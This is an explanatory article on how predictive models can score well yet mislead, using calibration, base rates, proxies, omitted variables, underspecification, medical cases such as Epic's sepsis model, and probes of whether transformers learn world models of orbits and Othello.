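# Can an AI system that predicts outcomes accurately still be wrong in practice?

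## What do "accurate" and "wrong" mean for a system that predicts?

A predictive system takes facts about a case and estimates something nobody has yet observed. Weather services use such systems to forecast rain, and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's chance of dying in surgery. They range from formulas short enough to work out on paper to neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. People mostly judge them by their accuracy, which is how close their predictions come to the outcomes on average, measured by a stated score over a stated set of cases. High accuracy is a good reason to take a prediction seriously, but a system with a high score can still mislead the people who rely on it.

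### The parts of a predictive system

The ADNEX model, for example, estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its *inputs* are facts about the patient and the tumour, such as her age and the width of the lesion on ultrasound. Its *target*, what it predicts, is malignancy. The *model* is the rule that turns the inputs into a probability. Developers fitted this rule to *training data*, the records of 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012, by adjusting its numbers so that its output matched the known results as closely as possible. *Test cases* are patients whose records the developers did not use for fitting. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tests ADNEX on 894 women who joined a study between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

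Developers can test a model on some of their own patients held back for the purpose (internal validation) or on patients from another place or period (external validation). Either way, the result is an average over the cases tested. A system that gets 95% of its answers right may be right every time on nine-tenths of its cases and only half the time on the remaining tenth. A result from one group of patients also doesn't necessarily hold for another. Doctors developed the Wells score, a checklist for blood clots in the deep veins, for outpatients. On patients already in hospital, it ranked cases only slightly better than chance, according to the guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*.

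### Brier score, calibration and discrimination

Forecasters who know how their work will be marked have a reason to play to the marking scheme. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set out to remove that reason for the US Weather Bureau. Write *p* for the forecast probability, code the outcome *y* as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and average the squared gap over all *N* cases:

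Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

A perfect forecaster gets 0. One who is certain and wrong every time gets 1, and one who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Brier's own formula counts "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every figure; the figures here are on the modern scale.)

To see why gaming fails, suppose the true chance of rain is *t* and the forecaster announces *p*. The expected score is

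*t*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *t*)*p*² = (*p* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*)

The forecaster's announcement doesn't affect the term *t*(1 − *t*), which comes from the weather. The other term is zero only when *p* equals *t*, so a forecaster does best, on average, by announcing the probability she believes.

The Brier score combines two qualities, calibration and discrimination, and a system can do well on one and poorly on the other. Predictions are well calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 30% of the events given a 30% probability occur. Discrimination is how well the predictions rank cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. It is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and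 an AUC of 1 is perfect.

Brier's paper includes a series of ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. A forecaster who knew only the long-run frequency would announce 30% every time. Another might always tell the wet occasions from the dry ones but announce absurdly low probabilities of rain.

| Forecaster | Forecast on the 3 wet occasions | Forecast on the 7 dry ones | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score |
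|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the frequency | 30% | 30% | Yes | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Ranks perfectly | 2% | 1% | No | 1 | 0.29 |

The perfect ranker gets the worse Brier score, though the real forecasters in Brier's example did much better than both, with 0.095. A farmer who believed the ranker's 2% forecasts would leave the hay out in the rain three times, while one who had learned to read 2% as "rain" would never lose any. Such miscalibration is often easy to fix by mapping the old numbers onto better ones. Mapping can't help the forecaster who announces 30% every time, because all ten forecasts would still be tied. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about ADNEX, which had an AUC of 0.91 in their test. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but no woman would then be advised to have advanced surgery, however high her risk.

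A forecast that is calibrated overall can still be wrong for smaller groups. A 30% forecast of rain for a whole county can match the county's record exactly even though it rains on half of all days at the coast and a tenth of them inland. Van Calster and colleagues consider calibration for every combination of inputs practically unachievable, so a claim that a system "is calibrated" nearly always means calibrated over some broad group.

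### When the event is rare

Scores are at their most misleading for events that seldom happen. Suppose an event strikes 1 case in 1,000, and a detector is right 99% of the time both on cases that have the event and on cases that do not. In 100,000 cases the counts come out like this:

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

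Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are true. The detector errs on just 1% of the cases without the event, but there are so many of these cases that false alarms far outnumber true ones. The 99% figure measures how often the detector is right given whether the event occurs. Someone who receives an alarm doesn't know that yet, so they need to know what share of alarms are true.

A system that answers "no" every time detects nothing, yet it is right in 99,900 cases out of 100,000, an accuracy of 99.9% against the detector's 99%. If it is certain of "no" every time, its Brier score is 0.001, which also looks excellent. Comparing it with a forecaster who gives the base rate for every case exposes the problem, because that forecaster does just as well with no skill.

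The detector can still be useful. An alarm raises the probability of the event from 0.1% to 9%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 99,000. Whether 9% justifies action depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Surgeons who use ADNEX often operate more extensively once the probability of malignancy reaches 10%, so they accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. The detector gives about ten false alarms per true one, which falls just short of that standard. But a 9% probability would easily justify a cheap second test.

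### Four complaints about a prediction

When people say a prediction was wrong, they may mean any of four things, only some of which are faults in the model.

People who call a forecast wrong may mean that the event happened although the forecast made it unlikely. Rain should fall on about 30 of every 100 days with a 30% forecast, and misses at that stated rate are not the model's fault. If it never rained after a 30% forecast, the forecasts would be badly calibrated. Even very good forecasters of world events miss often. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the typical human "superforecaster" and the best specialised AI systems both score just under 69 on ForecastBench, an index where calling everything 50-50 scores 50 and omniscience scores 100.

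It takes many cases to show whether a model's probabilities are right, because a single miss is not enough evidence. In the test of ADNEX, the model's probabilities added up to about 353 malignant tumours, but the women had 434. That is too many more to be due to chance, so the probabilities themselves were wrong in the setting where the model was used.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) discusses a starker case, EuroSCORE, which predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, the model predicted nearly three deaths for every one that occurred. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so anyone who monitored only how well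 it ranked patients would have missed the problem.

A system can also give accurate probabilities for the wrong target. The standard example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using its inputs, its scores and the patients' later records from a large academic hospital. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need of care. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the next year's medical costs. Cost was a proxy for need, meaning a measured quantity used in place of another because the two are usually correlated.

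The algorithm predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the two groups' costs were also close at the top of the range. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they faced more barriers to getting care. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients therefore had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

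Better testing against cost would not have caught this. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new versions on the hospital's own data, one to predict cost and another to predict active chronic conditions. Each predicted the other's target reasonably well, yet the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% under the cost version and 26.7% under the illness version. The choice of target mattered far more than the accuracy figures would suggest. The researchers acknowledge that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since one aim of such programmes is to save money. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients, and a new target that combined cost with health reduced it by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's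 *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

Lastly, a forecast can be correct, and about the right quantity, and still lead to a worse decision. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that frail patients seldom recover from some disease, so doctors withhold a demanding treatment from them. The frail patients then fail to recover, including some whom the treatment would have saved, and the records match the forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model can discriminate well both before and after doctors start using it while its use harms patients. The doctors needed to know what would have happened if they had given the treatment, but calibration and discrimination only measure how well forecasts match what did happen.

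### What a model leaves out

A statistician writes the outcome as *y* = *f*(*x*) + *e*, where *x* stands for the chosen inputs and *e* for the error. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, treats *e* as the joint effect of all the inputs that the model omits, rather than as pure noise. These inputs are usually omitted because nobody knows what they are. Each is an unmodelled variable, something that affects the outcome but is not in the model. The quality of anaesthesia and aftercare, which improved over the decade, is a plausible example that could help explain EuroSCORE's drift. When an unmodelled variable moves together with the chosen inputs, fitting also attributes its effect to those inputs. Statisticians call this distortion omitted-variable bias.

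A model is misspecified when none of its possible settings matches the process that produces the data. Box's example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *RT*, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature through a constant *R*. Real molecules take up room and attract one another, so no value of *R* makes the law exact for any real gas. More measurements would give a more precise estimate of the best value of *R*, but the law would remain just as inexact. It is still an excellent approximation in many conditions, which is what Box meant by his heading "All models are wrong but some are useful". SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) traces the heading to a conference in April 1978.

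Box went on to argue that statisticians should worry most about dangerous errors that routine checks are unlikely to catch. He pointed out that even errors that look random may depend on an input nobody has recognised. People sometimes quote the line to excuse a bad model, which is nearly the reverse of his argument.

The gas law also shows that a model can do more than fit data, since its form follows from a physical picture of how molecules behave. AI researchers use the term "world model" for a representation of a domain's states and the rules by which they change, which a system can use to work out consequences. Someone with a long enough record of high water in a harbour can forecast the tides there very accurately from patterns in the record, without knowing that the moon affects them. But an engineer who wants to know how a new barrage would change those tides needs a model of the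 water, the seabed and the forces that move the water over it.

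## How can a model that lacks an important variable still score well?

Many models that lack an important variable still predict well because their other data reflect it, as the harbour forecaster's record of past tides reflects the moon's pull. An insurer can't observe how carefully its customers drive, but it knows how many claims they have made, and careless drivers tend to make more. The number of claims is a proxy for careless driving, and as long as the two move together, the insurer can predict next year's accidents fairly well. If careless drivers start paying for small repairs themselves, a clean record will be weaker evidence of careful driving, and the forecasts will get worse even though the insurer has changed nothing.

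### Good forecasts from wrong coefficients

Suppose an outcome *Y* depends on two variables, *X* and *Z*:

*Y* = *bX* + *cZ* + *u*

Here *b* is the change in *Y* when *X* rises by one unit and *Z* stays the same, *c* is the corresponding figure for *Z*, and *u* is noise unrelated to either. A developer who has no data on *Z* fits a straight line that predicts *Y* from *X* alone. The line with the smallest average squared error has a slope that tends, as the data grow, to Cov(*X*,*Y*)/Var(*X*). The variance, Var, measures how widely a quantity spreads, and the covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities move together. Putting the equation for *Y* into this formula gives

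slope → [*b*·Var(*X*) + *c*·Cov(*X*,*Z*) + Cov(*X*,*u*)] / Var(*X*) = *b* + *c*·Cov(*X*,*Z*)/Var(*X*)

because the noise has no covariance with *X*. The second term is the omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if *Z* has no effect on *Y* or if *Z* doesn't move with *X*.

The bias can be large enough to reverse the sign of the slope. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the example of students who spend the least time on their problem sets and get the highest grades. With invented figures, suppose an extra hour of study a week adds 2 points to a grade, an extra step of aptitude adds 5, and students who study an hour more are, on average, one step lower in aptitude. The slope of grades against study time is then 2 + 5 × (−1) = −3. A teacher with no measure of aptitude could still use this line to pick out students who are likely to get low grades. A student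 who took it as advice and studied an hour less a week would expect to gain 3 points but would lose 2.

More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of −3 more precise. Lange and Kording explain that finding the true effect takes either expert knowledge about which causes are plausible or a different kind of data, such as experimental results.

### When the proxy comes apart from the cause

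In the extreme case, the measured variable has no effect. Let *Y* equal an unmeasured variable *Z*, and let *X* have a correlation of 0.95 with *Z*. *X* and *Z* each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then *b* is 0 and *c* is 1, so the fitted slope tends to 0.95, and the model predicts 0.95*X*. With 10,000 training cases, the standard error of this slope is about 0.003, so the estimate is very precise even though the true effect of *X* is 0.

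The forecasts are excellent all the same. If *r* is the correlation between *X* and *Z* when people use the model, the mean squared error is

1 − 2(0.95)*r* + 0.95² = 1.9025 − 1.9*r*

At a correlation of 0.95, the error is 0.0975. Guessing the mean every time would give an error of 1, so the model explains about 90% of the variance. It would do just as well on test cases held back from the same data, because *X* and *Z* are correlated there too.

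| Correlation of *X* and *Z* in use | Model's mean squared error | Error from always guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.3825 | 1 |
| 0.475 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.9025 | 1 |

The model loses all its advantage over guessing the average outcome once the correlation has fallen by half. At zero correlation it does much worse than that guess, because it still makes extreme predictions whenever *X* is far from average. These predictions are now unrelated to the outcome, so their spread adds to the error. A weakening proxy is one form of distribution shift.

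### Why leaving out a true cause can improve the score

One might expect a developer who knows about *Z*, and can measure it, to do better by including it. For prediction this is sometimes false, as Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows by splitting a model's expected squared error into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

The noise would remain even if the developer knew the true equation. Bias is the systematic error that comes from using the wrong equation. Estimation variance arises because the developer estimates the coefficients from one sample, and another sample would have given somewhat different ones. Leaving out a true cause increases the bias. But it also leaves one fewer coefficient to estimate, so the estimation variance falls, sometimes by more than the squared bias rises.

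Take a true model with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and drop *x*₂. The general condition that Shmueli gives for linear models then comes down to roughly this: the incomplete model predicts better when

σ² > *n* · β₂² · Var(*x*₂) · (1 − ρ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, *n* is the number of training cases, β₂ is the true effect of *x*₂, and ρ is its correlation with *x*₁. Shmueli's list of favourable circumstances follows from the formula. Dropping a variable helps when the data are noisy, when the variable's effect is small, when it is highly correlated with the inputs that remain, and when the sample is small or the variable has a narrow range.

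Suppose the noise and both inputs have a variance of 1, the effect of *x*₂ is 0.1, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.95. The incomplete model then predicts better with up to about 1,025 training cases. If the inputs were uncorrelated, including *x*₂ would improve predictions after only 100 cases. In the correlated case, *x*₁ already contains most of the information in *x*₂, and it takes a lot of data to estimate the effect of the rest.

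Shmueli endorses Hagerty and Srinivasan's warning that researchers can't conclude a model is truer because it predicts better. The warning applies less to systems trained on millions of cases, since the true model eventually predicts best when the sample is large enough. But even a large sample can't reveal variables that nobody has recorded.

Good scores are therefore weak evidence that a model is complete, although bad scores are better evidence that something is missing. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) summarises the usual argument that a model that predicts poorly is more likely to misrepresent or omit relevant features of the process behind the data. The paper's case for judging explanations by their predictions applies to "causally consistent" models, those whose structure is consistent with the real causal relationships. If a model omits a cause that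 nobody has thought of, its developer has no way to know whether it meets this condition.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Even data on both the proxy and the cause may not be enough to identify the cause. Suppose the proxy *X* and the cause *Z* are identical in every training case, and the outcome is again *Z*. Then *wX* + (1 − *w*)*Z* predicts the outcome perfectly for any weight *w*. If *X* and *Z* later become uncorrelated, the mean squared error is 2*w*². A model that happened to put all its weight on *Z* will still be perfect, while one that put it all on *X* will have twice the error of always guessing the mean, and no test on the original data could have distinguished the two models.

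*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good test scores. The model the developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that sets the random values training starts from.

Their simplest example is an epidemic in which the model is exactly right and lacks no variable. People are susceptible, infected or recovered. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for *D* days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*. Case counts from those weeks reveal this difference but not β or *D* separately. The following figures, worked out for a growth rate of 0.1 a day, show how much is left open:

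| Days infectious (*D*) | Transmission rate (β) | Early growth per day | Share of population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 30% |

All three settings fit the early weeks equally well. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on which value of *D* the fitting procedure started from. Epidemiologists address this problem by using outside information, such as clinical data on how long patients remain infectious.

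The same problem arises with real proxies in genetics. Neighbouring genetic variants often occur together, so a variant with no effect on a trait can predict it as well as the variant that causes it. Developers usually sort the variants into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues used data from a mostly British group to build 1,000 models of pressure inside the eye, each keeping a different set of variants from the clusters. The models did about equally well on further British participants, but their results varied far more widely on participants the researchers classed as non-British. A model's rank in the British test was only weakly correlated with its rank in the non-British test (0.135).

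Larger neural networks behaved similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A bigger classifier, pre-trained on a much larger collection of images, got 86.2% of the ordinary photographs right and did far better on the degraded ones, but its copies still differed widely on some of those.

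D'Amour and colleagues also made ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs, again differing only in random starting values, and tested them on a type of camera not in the training data. The AUC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test. Two versions had almost the same calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital with the new camera could have received either version and could not have used the standard test to choose between them.

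There were only 287 images from the new camera, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A fairly clear remedy is for developers to list the conditions the system will have to cope with and test it under each of them, instead of relying on a single average. D'Amour and colleagues also saw reason for optimism because the models had equal scores, so choosing the one that behaves well elsewhere need not reduce accuracy on the original test.

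### Asthma and pneumonia

Testing several versions doesn't help when every accurate model picks up the same misleading pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example, a project from the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. They tried several methods on the same records. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each patient.

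Another method produced rules that people could read, including one that assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The models had no variable for intensive care, so the benefit of that care showed up as an effect of asthma.

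Suppose, with invented figures, that pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and would kill 20% of those with it under ordinary treatment. Intensive care cuts the death rate for asthmatic patients to 5%, and all of them get it while nobody else does. Asthma then raises the risk of death by 10 percentage points, and intensive care lowers it by 15. Since the two always occur together, the formula for omitted-variable bias shows that a model without intensive care gives asthma a coefficient of 10 − 15 = −5 points.

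This model would predict deaths correctly for as long as hospitals kept treating asthmatic patients as before. It would also score well on held-back test cases, because those patients had received the same care. But the project's purpose was to decide whom to admit. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of their low predicted risk would take away the treatment that had made the risk low. The developers could not just add intensive care as another input, because the system had to make its prediction before anyone decided on treatment.

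The project's researchers judged the neural network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression despite its lower AUC. They couldn't read the network's rules, but it had learned from the same records and had presumably absorbed the same asthma pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried that the network might contain other patterns of this kind that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model on pneumonia records that was about as accurate as the best opaque methods and showed each input's contribution as a graph. The asthma effect appeared again, and this time an expert could see and correct it.

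### The Epic sepsis model

In the asthma example, the inputs left out the doctors' response. A model can also go wrong because its inputs include signs of what doctors already think. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks predicted cancer very well, but a doctor who wants help with a diagnosis hasn't drawn any yet.

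Something similar happened with one of the most widely used prediction systems in American medicine, a sepsis model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The model, a form of logistic regression, gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

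Outside tests gave much lower figures. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, counting only scores from before the onset of sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, or 67%, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, or 7% of the 2,552, whom doctors had not given antibiotics in good time. An alert could have made the most difference for these patients.

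Other hospitals have had similar results to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model, covering about 923,000 hospital visits, and found an AUC of 0.65. AUCs at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to recognise in very sick patients.

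Epic's figures differed from everyone else's partly because Epic used a different definition of what counts as sepsis and when it starts. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the Michigan researchers, who accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but disagreed with its definition. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients.

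A more basic problem was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a substance that builds up when organs get too little oxygen), and these orders go into the health record. The doctor's suspicion may rest on things the record doesn't contain, such as how the patient looks. An order is a proxy for this suspicion, so it predicts sepsis well, but the doctor learns nothing new from a prediction based on it.

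*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's performance came from the period after doctors had begun to act. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and calculated the results for three periods. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

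| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases missed | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 21% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 62% | 8% |
| Only those before any such order as well | 0.47 | 80% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. Hospitals wanted the model to warn doctors about patients they had not yet noticed, and in this test it had no value for that purpose.

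Earlier predictions are also harder to make, with less in the record to base them on, so leaked suspicion doesn't explain all of the fall. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. When they left out everything after the first order, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The lack of early information could therefore account for much of the drop in Epic's model, and reliance on doctors' behaviour is a likely reason for the rest. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, using the model differently, had reported benefits for patients.

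Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. This is strong evidence that Epic had largely fixed the leak.

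The alerts remain hard to use. Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold in each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The threshold was 14 in one system and 37 in another, and between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. The researchers also had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count.

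A model's score also depends heavily on how researchers count its predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they used each patient's highest score, the model had an AUC of 0.86, missed 38% of sepsis cases and gave about 6 false alerts for every true one. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Doctors receive alerts hour by hour, so the second set of figures is closer to what they would experience. The tuned versions that Wong, Currey and colleagues tested did better on a similar measure, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within twelve hours.

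The second version of the model may still have some of the original problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits to hospitals in Massachusetts, and its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis. Under the definition that Epic used in training, the AUC was 0.89. It didn't fall when the researchers excluded predictions made after doctors had ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 when they kept only predictions from before the first lactate test. Epic's definition also counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor has ordered a culture and antibiotics, so if no doctor suspects the sepsis, a correct alarm from the model is scored as a false one.

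## Does accurate prediction show that a system has a correct model of the world?

The pneumonia models predicted deaths well without a variable for intensive care. Astronomy has a much older case of accurate prediction without the right causes. In the second century, Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre and had each planet move round a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moved round a larger one. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, use epicycles as an example of a false theory that gave accurate predictions. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described the orbits more simply and more accurately as ellipses with the Sun at one focus, but he couldn't explain why planets follow them. Isaac Newton did so later that century with the law of gravity:

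*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law and Newton's laws of motion. We can also use these laws to answer questions that we can't answer from the ellipses alone, such as how the tides work or what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun lost half its mass.

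Someone who knew only Kepler's ellipses could do as well on a test of planetary positions as someone who knew Newton's law, and their answers would differ only on a new kind of question.

### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave a neural network this kind of test. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star half to five times the Sun's mass. The network was a transformer, the type behind chatbots, with 109 million adjustable numbers. They trained it to predict the next position in each sequence of planetary positions.

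On solar systems that were not in its training data, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning that they explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The R² was this high partly because planets don't move far between observations. But compared with guessing that each planet would stay where it was, the network's mean squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and roughly 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

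Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a small amount of data) to predict forces instead of positions. They gave it the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger version, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity its predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all physically meaningless. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

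Symbolic regression can produce strange formulas from any noisy predictions, so a control is important. The control was a very simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The examples therefore contained enough information to yield Newton's law when a system represented the situation in the right terms.

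Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading chatbots of mid-2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times, and asked it to estimate the force at the rest. Most of the estimates were poor. The researchers didn't tell the chatbots that the values were forces, so the task tested whether they would recognise gravity, which is harder than stating Newton's law. Newer models may well do better.

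### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a network could understand orbits in some other way and still be bad at forces. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test. A few examples are always consistent with many rules, so any learner must favour some rules over others. The rules it tends to favour are its inductive bias. A network that had organised its knowledge around masses, positions and velocities should favour rules that depend on those quantities. The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, works as follows:

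1. The researchers choose a world model to look for. It assigns a state to every input. In the board game Othello, for example, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
2. They make up a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state. For Othello, they gave each board a 0 or a 1 at random.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset and record what it predicts for other inputs.
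4. They repeat this with 100 datasets of 100 examples each, starting from a fresh copy every time.
5. They compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies. Inputs with the same state should get the same prediction, and inputs with different states should often get different ones.

Write φ(*x*) for the state of input *x*, and *m*(*x*) for the prediction that a fine-tuned copy makes for it. The two scores are then

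respecting state = P[*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) given φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)]

distinguishing state = 1 − P[*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) given φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)]

Both scores are necessary because a network that output 1 for every input would score perfectly on respecting state without distinguishing any states. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

Orbits don't have a short list of possible states, so the test for them was whether the network treated two orbits as similar whenever a comparison model that knew their true states did. It often didn't, giving similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

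### Enough of the board to list the legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network, including a transformer, on the move lists of 20 million games without showing them a board. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time, which might suggest that it had learned a model of the board.

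The transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on the probe for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing state. An identical network that had never trained on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had made the transformer worse at telling boards apart.

The likely reason is that different boards can have the same legal moves, and distinguishing such boards doesn't help a network that only has to predict a legal move. Vafa and colleagues checked this by scoring pairs of boards with the same legal moves separately from pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.63 for distinguishing boards with different legal moves but only 0.46 for boards with the same ones, and the other four kinds of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstruction was often wrong but still had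 exactly the right legal moves.

These networks had still learned a good deal about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to report which player had more discs, the transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a copy that had not trained on games. Networks that scored better on the probe also tended to do better on new tasks like this one. The Othello results suggest a partial model of the board, with gaps where the training task didn't require detail.

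### Ellipses or forces

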